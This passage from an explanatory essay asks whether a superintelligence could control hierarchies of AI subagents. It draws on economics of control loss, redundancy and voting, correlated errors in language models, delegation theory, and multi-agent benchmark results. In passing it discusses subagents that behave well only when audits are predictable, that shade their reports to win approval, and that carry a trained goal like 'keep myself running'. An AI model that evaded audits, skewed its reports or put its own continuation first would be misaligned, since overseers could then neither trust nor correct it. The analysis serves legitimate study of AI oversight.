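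Anthony Downs, another economist, added a motive. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) argued that officials interpret orders to suit themselves, their section or a policy they favour. He thought that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level, until much of what junior staff do has nothing to do with the goals at the top. Reports going up are distorted too, so the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. *Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) developed the theory at book length and included a "Law of Diminishing Control," under which control from the top weakens as an organisation grows.

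The best evidence for garbling came from psychology. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frederic Bartlett had people pass a text or a drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. One drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen copies. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) cites a later review that found the same pattern in almost every experiment of this kind.

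A superintelligence could avoid this problem by sending the exact text of its goal to a million subagents at once. But some agent would still have to turn "keep the grid stable" into thousands of specific instructions, and each level that does so may get some of them wrong. Reports would also have to shrink on the way up. A fully occupied executive can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones, and a superintelligence working at its full channel capacity would have to do the same.

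### Williamson's model

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned control loss into a formula. He defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A hierarchy with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so if α is the same at each one, the fraction that survives to the bottom is

A = α^(*n* − 1)

If everyone above the bottom level has *s* subordinates, there are *s*^(*n* − 1) workers. Measured in units of one worker's output, the work that serves the principal's intentions is (α*s*)^(*n* − 1). The table gives the results for ten subordinates each and 90 per cent compliance.

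| Handovers | Workers | Intentions that survive | Controlled work | Uncontrolled work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 81% | 81 | 19 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 6,561 | 3,439 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 531,441 | 468,559 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 48% | 4,782,969 | 5,217,031 |

Each added level multiplies the controlled work here by nine, but the uncontrolled work grows faster. Between four and six handovers, controlled work rises 81-fold and uncontrolled work about 136-fold.

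Williamson's firm stops growing because it has to pay for both. His profit formula, as Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, gives it, is

P(α*s*)^(*n* − 1) − *w* Σ *s*^(*i* − 1) β^(*n* − *i*)

where P is the value of one unit of controlled work, *w* is a worker's wage, β is the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below, and the sum runs over the levels from *i* = 1 at the top to *n* at the bottom. Suppose that P is twice the wage and that pay doubles with each step up. The profit, measured in workers' wages, is then 38 with 100 workers, 210 with 1,000 and 626 with 10,000. With 100,000 workers, the firm loses 6,894. The owner should therefore stop at four handovers, even though a third of the work already goes astray.

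This limit depends strongly on what delegates cost. If a supervising subagent cost no more than any other, and a unit of controlled work were worth a hundred times that cost, the most profitable hierarchy would have about 42 handovers. It would need more workers than anyone could build, and only about one per cent of the principal's intentions would reach the bottom layer. Cheap delegates would therefore remove the financial reason to stop expanding the hierarchy, but they would not improve control.

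In Williamson's model, uncontrolled work costs only wages. A subagent that misunderstands its orders might also do damage, for example by opening the wrong valve. If each unit of uncontrolled work did as much harm as a controlled unit did good, the net benefit in the table would peak at 62,882 units after six handovers, and a seventh would turn it into a net loss. How many levels a superintelligence should add therefore depends on how much damage misdirected subagents can do.

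It could also use fewer levels. If each supervisor has a hundred subordinates, reaching 10,000 workers takes two handovers instead of four. That improves control as long as each handover still preserves more than 81 per cent of the intentions. But supervising so many people probably lowers compliance, and Williamson allowed for this in a second version of his model.

Neither version explains why α is below one. The 90 per cent in the example is an assumption, and Mookherjee says that much of the later work has tried to derive the loss from people's incentives but has not yet fully succeeded.

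### Why monitoring need not lose control at every level

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz made the best-known attempt in 1978 and found no limit on firm size. In their model, employees may shirk. A supervisor catches some of them and the firm docks their pay, so employees work harder when they are more likely to be checked. Supervisors may shirk too, and the level above checks them in the same way.

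In the argument Mookherjee sets out, an owner can make more money by supervising a group of workers than by doing the work herself. She can then replace the workers with supervisors, monitor them just as closely and pay them the same, and each of them can supervise a group below in the same way. Every level repeats an arrangement that already makes money, so profit grows without limit as she adds levels.

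An example shows how this differs from Williamson's model. Suppose an owner who works full time can watch ten people closely enough to keep each working 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor who works 90 per cent of the time can watch only nine people that closely. After six handovers there are 10 × 9⁵, or 590,490, workers, and 90 per cent of their time comes to 531,441 units of work. Williamson's example yields the same amount of controlled work, but with far more workers and a loss of 47 per cent instead of 10. The loss is smaller here because a supervisor's failings reduce how many people the supervisor can watch, rather than spoiling the work of everyone underneath.

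Yingyi Qian combined the two models in 1994, multiplying the workers' output by the effort of every supervisor above them. If everyone can be made to work full time, the firm can still grow without limit. If everyone always works slightly less than full time, the product shrinks towards zero as levels are added, which limits the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through its effect on subordinates.

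Whether control loss compounds across layers of subagents depends on what the supervisors do. A supervisor that only checks whether others are doing their jobs resembles the ones in Calvo and Wellisz's model. But a supervisor that also plans the work can ruin it with a bad plan, however diligently the subagents below carry it out, and the loss then compounds as Williamson and Qian assumed. A principal could reduce this loss by separating the two roles, with few levels of planners and as many levels of checkers as it needs.

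The checks also have to be unpredictable. Calvo and Wellisz found that if employees know when a supervisor is watching, they work only at those times. To keep a hundred people working half the week, the owner would ultimately need fifty weeks of her own time every week, so the size of the firm is limited after all. Random audits remove this limit, and Tullock recommended reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning. A superintelligence would face the same limit if its subagents could tell an audit from ordinary work.

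The result remains in dispute. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that the economists Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee reports that it holds in several more realistic versions, including one in which the firm judges supervisors by their workers' output. The result also assumes that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence, so the owner has to pay supervisors to disclose it. In one later model, this collusion limits the firm's size. In another, neighbouring supervisors have overlapping territories and check each other's reports, and the firm can keep growing sideways.

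### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The engineering argument is older than Williamson's model. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which began as lectures in 1952 and was published in 1956, showed that a circuit can be reliable even if every part sometimes fails.

The simplest version of the idea is a majority vote. Suppose three checkers each answer a yes-or-no question and are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases and exactly two are wrong in 2.7 per cent, so the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the two extra checkers cost money without improving accuracy.

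Von Neumann's circuits repeat the vote as a signal passes through them. A bundle of wires carries each signal, which counts as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1. Faults gradually increase the share of wires that disagree with the majority. Gács (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, identifies the restoring unit as the key element. If that share is below three in ten, the unit suppresses the minority before the signal goes further.

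The same method could protect an order on its way down a hierarchy. Suppose several officers at each level read all the copies of a yes-or-no order from the level above, and each passes on the majority version. Each officer independently gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how often most of the final copies would be wrong.

| Officers at each level | After 1 handover | After 6 | After 20 |
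|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15% | 34% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With one officer at each level, the order ends up little better than a coin toss. Three officers only slow the decline. With eleven, the error builds up so slowly that the number of levels hardly matters. Adding officers cuts the error so quickly that a much taller hierarchy needs only a few more at each level. Von Neumann's circuits have the same advantage. According to Gács, the number of unreliable parts needed to replace a circuit of N perfect parts is proportional to N log N. A circuit with a million parts would therefore need only about twice as many unreliable parts for each perfect one as a circuit with a thousand.

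This helps with the worry that every checker needs another checker. The restoring units are made of the same unreliable parts as the rest of the circuit, but the design still works as long as those parts are reliable enough. Downs stated the worry as a law that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. But the second organisation can be smaller. If each organisation needed a controlling body a tenth of its own size, and each controlling body needed the same, all the controllers together would be only a ninth the size of the original organisation.

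However, a superintelligence would have to keep correcting its subagents' instructions. Gács (1986) points out that any information stored in a computer with unreliable parts, even temporarily, will decay unless the computer actively maintains it.

Voting also requires comparable answers. Three subagents can vote on whether a bridge is safe, but if they are asked to design one, they will produce three different designs, all of which may be good, with no majority. The principal would have to break the design into smaller questions or find some other test, such as a simulation of the load.

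### How often language models make the same mistake

The gain from voting depends on whether the checkers make different mistakes. If every checker gets the same 5 per cent of cases wrong, adding more checkers cannot bring the error rate below 5 per cent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

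On Helm, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 for random choices among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 for random choices. If two of three checkers choose the same wrong answer, they outvote a third that is right, but if they choose different wrong answers, all three disagree and the principal at least knows something is wrong.

On Helm, two models from different companies agreed on their errors only about two percentage points less often than two from the same company, other things being equal. Accuracy mattered much more. The study's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 per cent of their shared errors, and that two models one standard deviation above the average agree on about 74 per cent. Goel and colleagues, in concurrent work, also found that more capable models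 make more similar mistakes.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on their errors more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both give the right answer count as agreeing on an error. The agreement rate also leaves out how often two models both get a question wrong, which anyone designing a voting scheme would need to know. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more alike or less alike.

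Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades the others' work, using its own answers as the answer key. Judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they passed mistakes they would have made too. The excess was often largest for models from their own company. They gave too little credit to better models, whose correct answers they marked wrong. A principal that used older subagents to check newer ones would run into the second problem, and would lose good work as well as let bad work through.

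They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Six independent rankings would leave out nearly as many, so the twenty models acted more like six independent ones. Some of this agreement may be justified, since some applicants are unsuitable. But a principal that counts twenty different models as twenty independent opinions will be too confident.

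A superintelligence might do better by making its checkers different on purpose. It could train them on separate data or give them different evidence, for example by having one read the report while another measures the water level. Giving them different evidence seems more promising, because two models with the same blind spots may then still notice different things.

### Errors with and without a checking hub

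*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives a bound on how errors grow when AI agents divide up a job. Each of *n* agents does one subtask and gets it wrong with probability *p*. The job fails if any error remains at the end. The amplification factor, *A*, is the job's probability of failure divided by *p*.

Without a check, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*, so A ≤ *n*. If a central hub reviews all the outputs and catches each error with probability *d*, each agent's uncaught error rate is *p*(1 − *d*), and A ≤ *n*(1 − *d*). In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software update with a 10 per cent error rate each. Without a reviewer, the update fails 27.1 per cent of the time, so A is 2.71. A reviewer that catches half the errors reduces the failure rate to about 14.3 per cent and A to 1.43.

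The proof assumes that errors are independent and that the hub's detection rate stays the same across subtasks. The bound holds even if errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If all three agents always failed together, the update would fail only 10 per cent of the time, but each failure would affect all three agents' work.

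The second assumption matters more, because the detection rate depends on the kind of error. A hub built on the same model as its workers may catch typing mistakes reliably and miss every mistake that comes from a shared misconception. The hub also has to catch a larger share of errors as the team grows. Guaranteeing that the team fails no more often than one agent does on one subtask requires *d* to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 67 per cent for three agents and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

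A large A does not by itself count against delegation. A is measured against one agent doing one subtask, and a single agent that did all three subtasks with the same error rate would also fail 27.1 per cent of the time, so the extra failures come from the size of the job. (Amplification measured in real agent teams is a different ratio, and Banu warns against putting those measurements into the formula.) Delegation adds errors of its own mainly when one agent has to build on another's work. In a second theorem about handovers, Banu shows that the receiver cannot learn more about the sender's result than the message contains, so anything a summary leaves out is lost unless the receiver has another source.

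### Checking against the original goal

Williamson assumed that once a level has lost part of the principal's intention, no later level restores it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption and reject Marris and Mueller's model, in which organisations can grow forever without becoming less efficient. They read it as requiring a copy to be more faithful than the original, which is impossible. But a copy can easily be more faithful than the copy before it. A clerk who receives an order to "shut the sluice gaet" will pass it on with the spelling corrected, because English has enough redundancy to show what the sender meant.

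A clerk who receives a correctly spelled order to shut the wrong gate can't notice the mistake without knowing what the order was for. So it matters a great deal what each level's work is checked against. Suppose that every level spoils a tenth of what reaches it intact, and that a check then repairs half of the errors it could find. A check that compares each level's orders only with those from the level above can find only new errors, while one that compares them with the principal's original goal can also find old errors that earlier checks missed.

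| Handovers | Lost with no check | Lost with a check against the level above | Lost with a check against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 47% | 26% | 9% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 9% |

In the last column, the loss never rises above 9.1 per cent, however many levels there are. Both kinds of check are equally good at spotting the errors they are given, but only the kind in the last column stops the loss from building up.

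Downs recommended something similar for bureaucracies. He thought that people at the top need redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to find out how much the official channels distort information. Bypassing takes a lot of effort for a minister with thousands of staff. It would take much less for a superintelligence, which could attach its original goal and the reasons for each decision to every order. Checking an order against that goal would still get harder further down. Closing a hospital clearly conflicts with keeping a city healthy, but it is much harder to tell whether a particular pump setting does.

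The channel for these checks also has to keep working. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn added time to Williamson's model and ran a simulation in which the quality of communication between levels fluctuates. They concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because control falls so low that the people at the top can no longer tell what is wrong. The simulation makes this plausible for organisations that depend on their ordinary reports. But "eventually" could be a very long time, and a principal with a separate way of inspecting its subagents could still diagnose problems after the reports had become useless.

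The 9 per cent figure depends on each new check having an independent chance of finding an old error. If the checkers are alike, an error that gets past the first will probably get past the rest, and the figures in the last column will be closer to those in the middle one. Sending every subagent the original goal also doesn't help if they all misread it. If a thousand subagents all took "reduce reported faults" to mean "stop reporting faults", they would pass one another's checks at every level.

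## Whether shared goals remove the principal-agent problem

Subagents that misread a goal are still trying to serve it. Economists have worried more about delegates who understand the goal but prefer something else, which they call the principal-agent problem. It arises when a delegate has goals of its own and the principal can't see everything the delegate does or knows. Some writers on AI think a superintelligence could avoid this problem by delegating to copies of itself, because the copies would have the same goals.

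Economists distinguish hidden action, where the principal can't observe what the delegate does, from hidden information, where the delegate knows something the principal doesn't. The company that employed Beer's salesman Tom saw only his forms, so it couldn't see that he spent an afternoon on the beach. Tom also had hidden information, because he knew which clients were reliable. If he had cared about the company's planning as much as its managers did, neither problem would have done much harm.

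### When it pays to hand over a decision

The standard model of delegation, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström, measures how much a principal loses when the delegate has information the principal lacks. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues analyse a simple version in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009). The right action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the delegate sees it. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action the delegate takes and the right one. The delegate's loss is calculated the same way, except that its preferred action is always higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b, called its bias.

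The number might be how far to open a dam's sluice. A subagent at the dam can see the river, but it prefers to open the sluice further than the principal would, perhaps because its training penalised floods more heavily than wasted water.

A principal that decides without the subagent does best to open the sluice halfway, for an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the subagent full discretion, every action is too high by b, so the loss is b². Delegation therefore gives the smaller loss when b is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. At b = 0.1, the loss from delegating is 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from deciding without the subagent.

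The principal can do slightly better by setting a ceiling. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best ceiling is 1 − b when b is at most 1/2, and that a more complicated rule can't improve on it, even if it uses chance. With a bias of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9, the subagent picks the action it prefers until the right action reaches 0.8. Above that it always picks 0.9, which is at most 0.1 too high or too low. The average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087.

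The principal could also ask the subagent what it sees and then make the decision itself. But a subagent that wants a higher number has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal that knows this will discount what it hears, so the subagent can't convey precise information. Goltsman and colleagues show that the loss is at least b(1 − b)/3, even if a neutral mediator carries the messages. Direct conversation can achieve this minimum only when b is at most 1/8. The table compares the three arrangements with the loss of 0.083 from deciding in ignorance.

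| Bias | Full discretion | Best ceiling | Asking, then deciding (at best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, the principal loses at least three times as much by consulting the subagent as by letting it do what it likes. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more generally that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent, not just consult it, unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep subagents safe by approving each decision. Presumably a subagent that needs approval proposes whatever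 will get approved, so its proposals reveal less of what it knows.

If a superintelligence already knew the right setting of the sluice to within a tenth of the range, the bias at which full discretion stops being worthwhile would also fall to a tenth of its value, or 0.029. A principal that knows nearly as much as its delegates can therefore tolerate very little bias in them. But the model ignores the limits on the principal's attention. A superintelligence working at its full channel capacity might have to delegate decisions that it would have made better itself.

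Writers on this model generally find that delegates whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that when preferences are sufficiently aligned, the best rule is to let the delegate choose freely within a range. In other cases it can be better to forbid intermediate options. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the example of a jury that suspects murder but can't be sure. Jurors may be tempted to convict on a lesser charge, so the judge tells them to do so only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

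Anesi and Seidmann also found that, for intermediate levels of bias, the principal can do better with an amateur who can't tell some situations apart than with an equally biased expert. So a superintelligence that couldn't remove a subagent's bias might gain by keeping some information from it, though it would still benefit less than from delegating to an unbiased expert.

### Effort that nobody sees

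So far the subagent at the dam has known the right action without having to investigate. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, add hidden action by letting the delegate choose how much effort to put into an investigation. More effort makes the investigation more likely to succeed, and if it fails, the delegate learns nothing. The principal observes only the final decision, not the effort or the result.

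Under certain conditions on the cost of effort, the principal prefers a subagent with a small bias to one with none. Suppose the bias, b, is 0.1. A subagent that has learned nothing would like to choose 0.6, so the principal forbids everything from just above 0.5 to a little over 0.7. An ignorant subagent then has to settle for 0.5, which gives it more reason to investigate. The principal doesn't mind, because 0.5 is its own best guess. An unbiased subagent would choose 0.5 anyway, and forbidding that choice to punish its ignorance would also hurt the principal.

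The unbiased subagent needs an incentive because it agrees with the principal about the sluice but not about effort. It bears all the effort of investigating, which the principal ignores, so it investigates less than the principal would like. A copy that weighed its computing time exactly as the principal did would need no incentive. Shared goals can therefore remove the problem of hidden action, but only if they cover effort as well as the outcome.

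### The argument from copies

Copying seems to offer all of this at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that large human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give all their members the same purpose. He contrasted them with a "copy clan," a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage, which appears in a list of software's advantages that also includes the ease of making copies.

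In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applies the idea to a company. He imagines copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replacing all 30,000 of the firm's middle managers. He writes that "there is no principal-agent problem" in which employees pursue something other than the firm's profits or lack the judgement to see what matters most. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learned. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that fully automated firms will work roughly this way.

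Patel's claim also applies only within the firm. In a footnote he expects a worse principal-agent problem between the AI managers, who would know everything about the business, and the shareholders, who would know roughly nothing. Copying removes differences in goals between managers, but every copy keeps whatever bias the original had relative to the shareholders' goals. If a hundred independent managers each had a bias of 0.1 in a random direction, their biases would largely cancel, leaving an average of about 0.01, whereas a hundred copies of one such manager would have an average bias of 0.1.

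Carl Shulman makes the argument about emulations, which are programs that closely imitate a particular human brain, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He accepts that copies of an emulation would diverge once they were running, but argues that evolutionary pressure would still favour "superorganisms," groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

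This seems to contradict Landry and Ellen, who expect selection to favour components that serve themselves. Both could be right, though, since selection can act within groups or between them. A selfish subagent may make more copies of itself than a loyal one in the same group, but groups full of selfish members may lose to groups that cooperate. If so, a superintelligence without rivals would have no competition between groups to help keep its subagents loyal.

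### How copies come apart

Shulman suggested that a single central emulation could keep its values uniform by allowing only short-lived copies of itself. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this could greatly reduce innovation. It may be hard to merge copies that have adapted to different tasks into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy that has specialised in it.

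Patel's firm relies on both specialising and merging, so Hanson's objection applies to it. A superintelligence might well find a way to merge its copies. Until it did, it would have to choose between copies that learn little and so stay the same, and copies that learn more but may develop different goals.

As a rough calculation, suppose each task changes a copy's bias by 0.01 in a random direction. In the sluice model, the average loss from full discretion then rises by 0.0001 with each task and reaches 0.01 after a hundred tasks, the same loss as from a fixed bias of 0.1. If every change went in the same direction, the copy's bias would reach 0.1 after ten tasks and pass 0.29 after 29, when the principal would do better to ignore the copy and guess. Changes in the same direction seem more likely when a copy does the same kind of work every day. A fresh copy would have no bias but would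 have to learn the job again.

Shulman also proposed testing emulations' loyalty with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. Hanson answered that genetic and cultural evolution had long been adapting human minds to loyal teams, which suggests there may be few easy improvements left. His reply is weaker for AI systems that don't start from human brains. Identical copies also need less testing, because a result for one holds for all of them. But once copies have different memories, the principal has to test them separately.

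Even exact copies with no memories can disagree if their goals refer to themselves. Suppose two identical subagents each have the goal "keep my building at 20 degrees," and both buildings draw heat from one boiler. The boiler provides enough heat for both in a mild week, but in a cold week each subagent will try to take more than its share, because "my building" refers to a different building for each of them. Similarly, a thousand copies of an ambitious manager might each want the top job for themselves.

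The principal can sometimes fix this by rewriting the goal as "keep all the buildings as close to 20 degrees as the boiler allows." That is easy when somebody wrote the goal down, but much harder when a system picked it up in training, since it may include something like "finish my own task" or "keep myself running" that nobody chose. A superintelligence with a goal of that kind couldn't make loyal subagents by copying itself exactly and would have to change the copies.

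### One goal but separate information

Even if a superintelligence managed all this and its subagents had exactly its goals, they would still see different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this case in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They defined a team as a group whose members want the same outcome but have different information. Each member follows a rule that gives an action for whatever it might observe. Marschak and Radner wanted to find which combination of rules is best for the team and how much any further communication would be worth.

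A small example shows how separate information can hurt a team that agrees on everything. Two lorries must each cross a river by the north or south bridge. They should travel together for safety, unless both have heavy loads, because neither bridge can bear two heavy lorries. Each load is heavy half the time, and each driver, a subagent, knows only its own load.

If both drivers always take the north bridge, they go wrong only when both loads are heavy, which is a quarter of the time. No other pair of rules does better. Any pair that is right whenever at least one load is light must send both drivers to the same bridge whatever they carry, so it fails when both loads are heavy. Tossing a shared coin to choose between pairs of rules doesn't help, since every pair fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases.

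The drivers in this example already know each other's rules and trust each other completely, which is the advantage that copies have over people. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them, but they would succeed every time if the first driver could send the second one bit saying whether its load is heavy. That message is worth a quarter of whatever is at stake, so the team should send it if sending it uses up less than that.

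For two lorries, one bit is enough. If a thousand subagents' right actions all depended on what the others saw, something would have to gather a thousand observations and work out a plan before it was too late to act. Patel expects copies to exchange their internal states directly, with practically no miscommunication. Even then, the messages would take time to arrive and use up channel capacity.

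### The difficulty of planning for a team

Choosing the rules is also hard. Computer scientists study planning with a model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees the state of a system and picks an action, and the state and action determine the reward and the odds of each next state. In a partially observable version, the agent sees only clues to the state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes the version for teams, in which each agent acts only on its own clues, but its actions can affect all the others. The agents share a single reward, so they have no conflict of interest.

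*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), a reissue of earlier work by Daniel Bernstein and colleagues, proves that finding the best plan for such a team over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. Stated as a yes-or-no question, the problem is whether any joint plan can reach a given score. NEXP-complete means that this problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Exponential time roughly means that every small addition to the problem's description multiplies the time needed.

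The difficulty comes from the number of possible plans. Suppose each agent has two possible actions and gets one of two possible clues after each step. A three-step plan specifies seven actions: one for the first step, two for the second (one for each clue) and four for the third. One agent has 2⁷, or 128, possible plans, so two agents have 16,384 pairs of plans. For five steps, there are about 4.6 billion billion pairs. A computer that could try all of those in one second would need about 585 billion years to try all the six-step pairs.

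A single agent avoids most of this. It can consider each history of actions and clues separately, because what it would have done after a different history makes no difference now. Over five steps it has only 341 histories, and it can find the best action for each by working backwards from the last step. With two agents, each agent's best action depends on what the other would do after every history the other might have had, so the planner has to choose both agents' actions for all histories together.

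Efficient methods exist for a single agent that sees the state. When the agent sees only clues, the problem is probably hard, but nobody has proved that it has no efficient method. For teams, Bernstein and colleagues' result proves that no efficient method exists, because some problems in NEXP can't be solved in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. Greater intelligence can't get around this limit, because it applies to every possible method.

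However, the theorem is about finding the best plan in the hardest cases, and many cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that planning gets easier when the agents are independent, but not just because the team has fixed goals to reach. If no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they see, and all their observations together would reveal the state, the problem is only NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, although finding one may still take very long. Two pumps in separate valleys might meet these conditions, unlike two on the same river. This result is much like Ashby's advice to look for a machine whose parts work independently.

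A planner can also restrict itself to simple plans. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* represents some plans as small controllers. An agent with a two-state controller remembers only which state it is in. That state determines its action, and the state and the next clue together determine the next state. With two actions and two clues, there are only 64 such controllers that don't use chance, so two agents have 4,096 possible pairs, and each pair can run for any number of steps. A computer can find the best pair almost at once, but it may be worse than the best full plan because the agents forget nearly everything they have seen.

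A superintelligence would usually need only a good plan, not the best one, so the theorem doesn't show that it couldn't coordinate its copies. Hospitals and delivery firms coordinate large staffs with plans that nobody has proved optimal. But a plan that works well on ordinary days isn't guaranteed to work on difficult ones, and the planner may have no practical way to learn how much better the best plan would have been.

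### What the law says about subagents

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, doesn't assume that delegates share their principals' goals. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains that an agent generally may not appoint a subagent, with two main exceptions. It may do so if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests. Either way, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

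The exception for emergencies suits a distant subagent that can't wait for an answer. The rule on responsibility is harder to apply to AI. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that act very fast, on a large scale and for reasons people can't interpret. He also notes that AI agents can fail to act in a user's interests without having interests of their own, partly because the companies that build them have other aims.

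Early AI agents could already create subagents to help with a task. Kolt asks whether those subagents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the person that agent works for. If they report only to the agent, the person learns only what the agent passes on about their work, even though the agent may itself need checking.

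## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Engineers already run teams in which one AI agent hands out tasks and others carry them out, so researchers can measure part of what was disputed earlier. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. Some experiments compare a team with a single agent that has the same amount of computing. Others let the team use more computing and measure what it gains. A principal that has reached its own limit needs the gain from added computing because, as Ashby argued, rearranging a fixed capacity does not increase it.

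### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a way of organising the agents. (This is a different Kim from the one whose team measured language models' shared errors.) The study used six benchmarks and nine models. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Every configuration on a benchmark had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a trial.

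They tested five ways of organising the work:

- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task and reviews what the other agents send back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

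Teams normally had three agents, plus a coordinator if the design included one. The table shows the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
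| Workbench | Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Step-by-step planning | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The centralised team raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, while independent agents lowered the rate on planning from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. Decentralised teams did best on web search and office work, with gains of 9.2 and 5.6 per cent. Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks, but results varied so much between tasks that this average is little use for any particular one.

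The agents' records suggest why the results differ so much. In one financial task, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, which uses the game Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two agents were not needed, because looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

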